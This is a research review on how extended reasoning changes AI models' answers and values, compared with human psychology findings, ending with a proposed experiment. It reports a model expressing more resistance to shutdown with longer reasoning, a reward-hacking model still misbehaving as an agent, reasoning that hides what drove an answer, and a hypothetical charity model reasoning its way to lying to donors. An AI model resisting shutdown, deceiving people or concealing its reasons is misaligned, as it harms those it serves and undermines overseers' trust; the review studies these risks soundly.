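Reasoning does not always make answers safer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, such as simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. They also asked models about topics such as being switched off, and Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more self-preservation when it reasoned for longer.

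This points the opposite way from Kaplan's result, but Kaplan had given the model a bad tendency that reasoning could counteract, while Gema and colleagues tested models as released. A longer passage about being switched off can also include more reasons against it. The model only wrote about self-preservation and did nothing to avoid being switched off, and the effect may not hold in newer models.

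Reasoning can also fail to counteract bad training. In another study that Kaplan cites, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on harmful medical advice with reasoning off and tested it with reasoning on. The model still gave bad answers, often after reasoning that read like a harmless justification. Their training set was entirely harmful, and Kaplan's model also gave bad answers after reasoning when all of its training data was harmful. It is unclear whether reasoning would protect larger models when only some of the data is harmful.

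### Discussion between copies of a model

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models alone and in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The copies discussed a moral dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. Each copy then reflected privately and gave a final opinion. The models rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to harm one person for the benefit of others.

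In dilemmas that involved harming a person directly, such as by pushing him off a bridge, the groups rated the harm as more acceptable than the single models did, with about 1.8 times the odds of a more accepting rating. Discussion made no reliable difference when the harm was indirect, such as by flipping a switch. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 changed the most, and GPT-4.1 changed reliably only in groups of three.

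A group of copies is about as like-minded as a group can be, so something like group polarization may be at work. Keshmirian and colleagues instead compare the result with studies in which people also became more accepting of such sacrifices after discussion. One of these, by Rokosz and colleagues (2025), traced the change to people paying more attention to consequences. The models varied, though five of the six became more willing to accept harm as a means to a good end. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that, overall, the models became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. But when measured separately, five of the six became less impartial, so greater impartiality is a doubtful explanation.

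The groups also generated far more text than the single models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of length. A single model that argued with itself for six rounds might have changed just as much. But QwQ and Qwen3 reason at length even when alone, and both still became more accepting in groups, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation. The private reflection doesn't show whether the change lasts, because each copy was reflecting on the discussion it had just had. The researchers measured ratings of imagined cases, not actions.

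### Actions, and changes that last

A model that answers questions well may still act badly. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model extra safety training on chat-style questions, it did well on chat tests but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent. Kaplan's questions are also in chat format, and two AI judges rated them as very likely to come from a test. How test-like a question looked did not predict how much drift it revealed, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, Kaplan asked the model only what it would do, so these experiments don't show whether reasoning would also keep harmful training from affecting its actions.

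A model's earlier answers can influence it only if they are still in its context. Kaplan tested this influence with a procedure much like a choice blindness experiment. Before each question, an unmodified Qwen model saw 100 earlier medical exchanges written as though it had given the answers itself. In one version, every answer was harmful. The Swedish participants had adopted about half of their false answers. Qwen, with reasoning on, answered the self-interest questions as well as it did after 100 correct exchanges, and gave no harmful answers to the 194 medical questions it finished. However, it ran out of tokens before finishing 46 of the 240 medical questions, compared with none after correct exchanges. Kaplan did not run this test with reasoning off, so we don't know whether reasoning protected the model or whether the false history would have had little effect anyway.

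Training is the other way an answer can have a lasting effect. Kaplan notes that developers increasingly filter a model's own outputs and use them to train it further. Suppose a company collects the answers a model gives after long reasoning and trains the model to give the same answers at once. If reasoning had made those answers slightly more utilitarian, or more likely to hold patients responsible for their illnesses, the next version would probably be disposed to give such answers without reasoning. In Kaplan's experiment, training on 6,000 examples was enough to change a small model's answers on subjects the examples never mentioned.

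## How far do the human findings carry over to AI systems?

People who describe a face before trying to recognise it do slightly worse, and people who explain their taste in posters seem less happy with the one they choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether AI models have similar trouble. They compared models' immediate answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning, using six tasks on which psychologists had found that thinking in words makes people do worse.

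### Six tasks that thinking makes harder for people

In the grammar task, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed them too. People can often do this without being able to state the rules. In the face task, the model saw a face and then had to pick out the same person from five similar faces. In the vehicle task, it learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback, over up to 15 rounds. One feature gave the right group for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle.

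The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Task | GPT-4o, at once | GPT-4o, reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at once | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden grammar (guessing gets 50%) | 87.5% | 64.4% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Faces (guessing gets 20%) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Vehicles (average rounds needed) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Spotting a contradiction (50%) | 53.2% | 93.9% | 65.2% | 67.5% |
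| Tilting cups (25%) | 38% | 40% | 42% | 38% |
| Apartments, close choice (25%) | 47% | 45% | 50% | 62% |
| Apartments, clear choice (25%) | 80% | 87% | 81% | 95% |

Reasoning usually made models worse at the first three tasks. All six models that took the face test recognised fewer people after reasoning, although one model's drop could be due to chance. In the vehicle task, GPT-4o kept relying on the general rule and stayed at eight out of ten. When the researchers told the models to match licence plates, reasoning no longer hurt their performance.

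The other three tasks gave mixed results. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true get worse at noticing the contradiction, but GPT-4o got much better at it, perhaps because its training data contained a great deal of formal logic. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got slightly worse. People find it easier to judge when water will reach the rim of a tilted cup if they imagine the movement, while reasoning made no reliable difference to the models. In the apartment task, people in the original experiment had to remember 48 facts, while the models had 320 in the prompt and could add up the good and bad points.

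The large experiment in Amsterdam found that thinking didn't hurt people's choices of apartments, just as it didn't hurt the models' choices. People and models may therefore differ less on this task than Liu and colleagues suggest.

The researchers also tested whether psychology had helped them find tasks on which reasoning does harm. Their study had 50 comparisons of answers with and without reasoning. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from an earlier collection of 378 such comparisons, and only 11 samples contained as many falls in performance as their own 50. The true odds are less extreme, because their 50 comparisons came from only six tasks, but psychology does seem to be a good place to look for tasks of this kind.

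These results are early, as most of the models came out in 2024 and reasoned only because the prompt told them to. The one that always reasoned, o1-preview, scored 57.7 per cent on a subset of the grammar problems, against 94.0 per cent for GPT-4o answering immediately, but other differences between the two models may explain the gap. All six tasks had a right answer, so they can't show whether reasoning changes what a model favours.

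### Losing a right answer

In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested newer models on 100 questions that people find easy, such as whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away when the boat needs repairing. Extended reasoning raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 3 points each. It helped a lot in some of the 20 categories, but GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on simple physics and Claude lost 20 on questions that depend on exactly what a phrase covers. Tang suggests that the models' first answers were right and that further reasoning led to wrong ones. However, each category has only five questions, so one or two could account for a 27-point drop.

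Longer reasoning also hurt performance in Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, which tested models on stories about what one character thinks another believes. On the hardest stories, which have up to four layers of belief, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.84 at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.69 at its highest. On easier stories, the reasoning setting made almost no difference. A small Qwen model scored 0.56 without reasoning, 0.48 with unlimited reasoning, and 0.71 when the researchers cut off its reasoning after 1,500 tokens.

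Part of this may come from the experiment's length limit, because a model whose answer was cut off would look as if it had thought too much. The researchers limited most outputs to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on the hardest stories clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

Counting errors among long answers can also mislead because a model may finish the problems it has right sooner. Suppose a model has the right answer to three problems out of four and finishes two of those three early. Its accuracy on the unfinished problems falls from 75 per cent to 50, although no answer has changed. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) separated this effect from real changes of answer in six models solving mathematics problems. For the smallest DeepSeek model, accuracy among unfinished problems fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and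 4,096 tokens. The removal of problems finished early lowered it by 16.8 points, while changes of answer on the problems still in progress raised it by 8.5.

Zhou and colleagues then tested directly how often the model lost a right answer by continuing to reason. They found 379 points at which the small DeepSeek model would have answered correctly if stopped, and let it continue four times from each. It lost the right answer 3.6 per cent of the time on average. It never lost the right answer at 348 of the points, and most of the losses came from a few problems.

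Models sometimes reason their way out of a right answer, but rarely on ordinary mathematics problems. This explanation can't account for o3's results, though, because the researchers set its reasoning level and gave it the same stories each time. As with people, the harm seems to depend heavily on the task.

### Does the reasoning text produce the answer?

If a model's answer is fixed before it starts reasoning, the reasoning can't change it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tested for this by interrupting the reasoning after every sentence and making the model answer. With one small Qwen model, the answer changed at some point on only 32 per cent of questions, and the model generated 760 more tokens on average after its last change. People seem to do something similar when they choose a car while reading the descriptions and then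 keep deliberating.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. The question can shape the reasoning, which then shapes the answer, or it can produce the answer directly, in which case the reasoning may only appear to have led to it. Researchers can tell the two apart by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how often the answers of 16 models depended on a single step of their reasoning. In most general-purpose models, this happened less than 18 per cent of the time. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, the figure was between 74 and 88 per cent on five of six tasks and 24 per cent on the sixth, a set of medical questions. A low figure doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless, because a model that checks its work twice can lose one of the checks without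 changing its answer.

Models' explanations can also leave out what influenced their answers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, much as people in choice-blindness experiments explained choices they had not made. It also cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), an earlier study found that the reasoning of models trained to reason was much more faithful than that of other models, but that study tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions.

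In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to stick to a supplied source, even one they would dispute. In 65 per cent of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o also departed from sources, but its reasoning usually discussed the layout of the document and never mentioned the departure, so it didn't show why the model had departed.

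Someone who wants to know a model's values should therefore be more cautious about its reasoning on moral questions than on long calculations. A model has to work through the steps to multiply large numbers reliably, but it can say at once that lying to a friend is wrong. Few verdicts changed in Madur's experiment, which is consistent with this, although nobody altered the reasoning to see whether the verdicts depended on it.

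### The human mechanisms, one at a time

Timothy Wilson thought that people who explain their taste give too much weight to whatever they can describe. The grammar and face results look similar, since what matters in both tasks is hard to put into words. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) give a third example in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were by far the best predictor, but the longer Claude Opus 4 reasoned, the less its predictions followed study hours and the more they followed sleep and stress.

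In the scores-and-weights model, this is a change in weights. It seems closer to what happened to the students who had to rate every feature of every university course, and may have given minor features too much weight as a result. It fits Wilson's description less well, because study time is the easiest reason to give. When Gema and colleagues included the grades of a few real students in the prompt, the model kept most of its weight on study hours.

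**Self-persuasion.** A model generates each new piece of text from everything before it, so an argument it has already written can influence what it writes next. Zhou and colleagues tested this influence by inserting a false correction into the small DeepSeek model's reasoning. The correction read as though the model had just found a mistake, and it presented a wrong answer as the right one. The model gave that wrong answer 64 per cent of the time when the researchers stopped its reasoning immediately afterwards. But when they let it continue, it finished with the right answer 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.4 per cent without the false correction.

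The Swedish participants who accepted a false answer about politics as their own were still some way from their original view a week later. The model recovered much better, but it could check its answer by redoing the calculation. Someone who finds "disagree" next to a statement about schools has no comparable way to check it. I expect a model would also recover less well on a moral question, though this experiment doesn't test that.

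A large model has probably read arguments on every side of most issues, so it is unlikely to lack arguments the way five like-minded neighbours do. Its reasoning can still become one-sided if an early guess determines which arguments it produces. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined failed attempts at interactive puzzles and traced each one to a single wrong belief formed in the first few steps. Models switched to the right belief in only 6.5 per cent of attempts, almost always because the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. They tended to invent evidence for the wrong belief, especially when they reasoned for longer.

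This is close to Abraham Tesser's account of the mere-thought effect, which was also weaker when people could see the painting they were thinking about. But the 6.5 per cent understates how often models correct themselves, because a model that noticed its mistake in time would have solved the puzzle and been left out of the analysis. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has a similar limitation. It found that wrong answers usually come from an early mistake followed by a long stretch of plausible reasoning, but hard problems also tend to produce both long reasoning and mistakes.

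Running several copies of a model doesn't necessarily help. The copies have the same parameters, so although each may mention different facts, any one copy could have produced them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied attempts that can be reliably judged. Otherwise it may only amplify the same mistakes. People solving the card puzzle together could judge answers reliably because anyone could check the explanation, but copies of a model discussing whether to push a man off a bridge have no such check.

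Small doubts about each step of a long moral argument can add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured something similar in puzzles where a model must track the exact order of a set of items through a series of moves. GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of the puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34 per cent of those that needed 30. If every move were equally risky, it would have solved about 47 per cent (0.78³) of the 30-move puzzles, so later moves seem to go wrong more often than early ones.

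Guo and colleagues attribute this to the model's attention, the mechanism by which it uses earlier text, which they think becomes less precise as the text grows. In their model, the chance of an error at step *d* is

ε(d) = ε₀ + c·d

GPT-4o's error rate starts at about 2 per cent and rises by about 0.1 percentage points with each step, reaching 3 per cent at the tenth step and 5 per cent at the thirtieth. Models that could run a program to track the moves solved between 76 and 94 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 17 to 42 per cent for models that reasoned only in text.

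The researchers limit this claim to tasks where one slip ruins the result, and make no prediction for open-ended ones. Moral reasoning is somewhere in between. A careless step in an argument about wild predators could lead to an absurd conclusion, but a model can notice the absurdity and recheck the argument, which it can't do with a misplaced item in a long list.

### What has no human counterpart

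A person who deliberates over a weekend is still slightly changed afterward. A model's reasoning doesn't change its parameters, so the effect ends with the conversation unless the developer has given the model some kind of memory. During the conversation, however, the exact text of the reasoning stays in the model's context.

Training also shapes the reasoning itself. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes how developers reward models for reaching answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. It suggests that models already have much of the ability to reason before this stage and mainly learn when to use it. It also cites work showing that when models stop to reconsider, they mostly confirm what they already had.

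If Mercier and Sperber are right that people reason in order to persuade, models first learned from reasoning meant to persuade, then practised on problems where persuasion isn't rewarded. That practice may be why the small DeepSeek model recovered so well from a false correction in mathematics. Nobody can grade moral reasoning the way they can grade mathematics, so we shouldn't assume that the benefit carries over to moral questions.

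Finally, a model can reason for much longer than the people in these experiments did. The longest condition in the mere-thought studies was five minutes. The largest budget Gema and colleagues allowed a model was 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 words, which would take a person some 80 minutes to say aloud. An agent working on a long task can produce many passages of that length. Some effects reverse in people after five minutes, so we can't predict from these studies what those effects might be in a model after a million words.

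### Three views of long reasoning

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives reasons to expect that long reasoning could change a model's goals. *Value systematization* describes how an agent may come to see its various values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, notice that many of these intuitions protect people's welfare, and end up caring mainly about welfare. Simplicity pushes an agent towards one principle that covers every case, while what Ngo calls conservatism pushes it to keep the values it already has.

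Suppose a model that answers letters for a charity has learned to be honest and kind to donors and useful to the charity. A donor asks whether her gift paid for a particular well, and it did not. If the model answers at once, it tells her the truth. If it reasons for a long time first, it concludes that all three values matter because they make people's lives better. A comforting lie would please the donor and bring in another gift, so by this principle the model should lie. Each step is fairly plausible, but the conclusion violates the model's original commitment to honesty.

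Ngo mainly describes changes during training, but reasoning could contribute to them. If developers train a model on its own conclusions about how to trade off its goals, those conclusions can become part of its parameters. The new principle could be good or bad. A model that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted in ideal circumstances, while one that values appearing trustworthy and forming emotional connections might come to value influence over people. Ngo finds it hard to predict which will happen, or to detect it when it does.

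There are also reasons to doubt that this will happen often. Someone whose values conflict can go with whichever feels stronger, as most people do, without looking for a principle. Ngo expects AI systems to need simplicity less than people do, because a large network has more room than a brain for many separate values. Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value such as acquiring resources shrinks to a narrow one such as acquiring money.

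On a second view, reasoning only makes a model better at what it is already trying to do. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report that models choosing between gambles picked almost perfectly by expected value when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. The simplest explanation is that the models were trying to do the same thing both times and did it better when they could reason. Ku and colleagues borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. On this view, the charity's model would tell the donor the truth either way, and reasoning would only help it write a better letter.

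Models don't always use the competence they have. *Trust, but Don't Verify* showed models a report whose margin of error was impossibly small. When they saw the report alone, nearly all spotted the flaw. When it was one of four conflicting sources, the false figures increased its influence by about 74 per cent as much as valid ones would have. On the subject where the flaw was easiest to see, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the figures in 29 per cent of its reasoning texts, and in about half of those it endorsed the source anyway.

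The third view is that reasoning helps a model apply its trained values more fully. A model that answers at once may respond to whatever is most prominent in the prompt, while a model that reasons can consider everything its training taught it to care about. Kaplan's results are the best evidence for this, because reasoning removed most of the bad answers after training on partly harmful medical advice. Claude's reasoning about misinformation could be another example, but there the fuller use of trained values overrode the task, which isn't always what the user wants.

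The results on self-preservation don't clearly favour any of the three explanations. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent. For o3 the share rose from 72 to 76 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1 it hardly changed, and most of the other safety questions that Gema and colleagues tested showed no clear trend. Sonnet 4 might have reasoned its way to a new concern, expressed one that its quick answers left out, or written the kind of introspective prose common in long passages about one's own end.

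### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test the three views with a simulated charity in which a model answers letters, records gifts and makes payments.

1. They write several hundred cases. In some, a single value clearly decides the matter. In others, two values conflict, as in the letter about the well, and the size of the gift at stake varies. In the rest, the only difficulty is a calculation.
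2. For half of the conflicts, the prompt states what each option would lead to, so there are no consequences left to work out.
3. They assign each case at random to a reasoning length, from none (or the shortest setting, on models that always reason) to 1,000, 16,000 and 200,000 tokens. Another group gets filler text in place of reasoning, as in Kaplan's experiment. Assigning the length avoids the problem that hard cases produce long reasoning by themselves.
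4. They record what the model says should be done and, separately, what it does when it can send the letter or change the records.
5. They repeat the cases in fresh conversations. Some start with nothing from before and others with a saved note of what the model concluded.
6. They train one copy of the model on its answers after long reasoning, without the reasoning text, and another on its quick answers. Then they test both without reasoning, on cases that have nothing to do with charities.

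Measuring actions matters because reasoning can change them in ways that answers don't show. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes agents that decided, after reasoning, not to use a tool they needed, or worded a search to confirm what they already assumed. Without reasoning, the same agents used the tool or searched neutrally.

| | Reasoning adds competence | It applies trained values more fully | It changes goals |
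|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with consequences stated | No change with length | Answers shift, then level off | Answers keep moving towards one principle |
| Cases that one value clearly decides | Fewer slips | Stay firm | Some reverse |
| Fresh conversation with nothing saved | Back to quick answers | Back to quick answers | Back to quick answers |
| Fresh conversation with the saved note | Helps with similar calculations | Helps with similar conflicts | Principle spreads to unlike cases |
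| Copy trained on long-reasoned answers | Better calculations | Quick answers resemble reasoned ones | Principle appears outside the charity |

All three views predict the same result for a fresh conversation with nothing saved, because the parameters have not changed. That test is still worth running, since it would show whether the model had kept something the researchers didn't know about. Cases that one value clearly decides are the most useful for telling the views apart. If a model reliably tells donors the truth after 1,000 tokens and lies to them on principle after 200,000, the change is hard to explain by greater competence or by fuller use of its trained honesty.

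To detect a rise in lying from 10 to 15 per cent of letters, the researchers would need about 680 independent answers at each length, which a model can easily supply. They would also have to rule out accumulated mistakes, since a model might lie because it had lost track of which well the donor asked about. To help with this, they could use Zhou and colleagues' method, restarting the model many times from the same point in its reasoning to see whether it usually ends up lying or did so only once.

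Researchers could also give the argument to a fresh copy of the model as someone else's work. In a study by Trouche and colleagues, people rejected more than half of their own arguments when they thought another person had written them. If the fresh copy finds the mistake, the long reasoning probably went wrong somewhere. If it accepts the argument and also lies to the donor, the argument can persuade the model outside the conversation that produced it.
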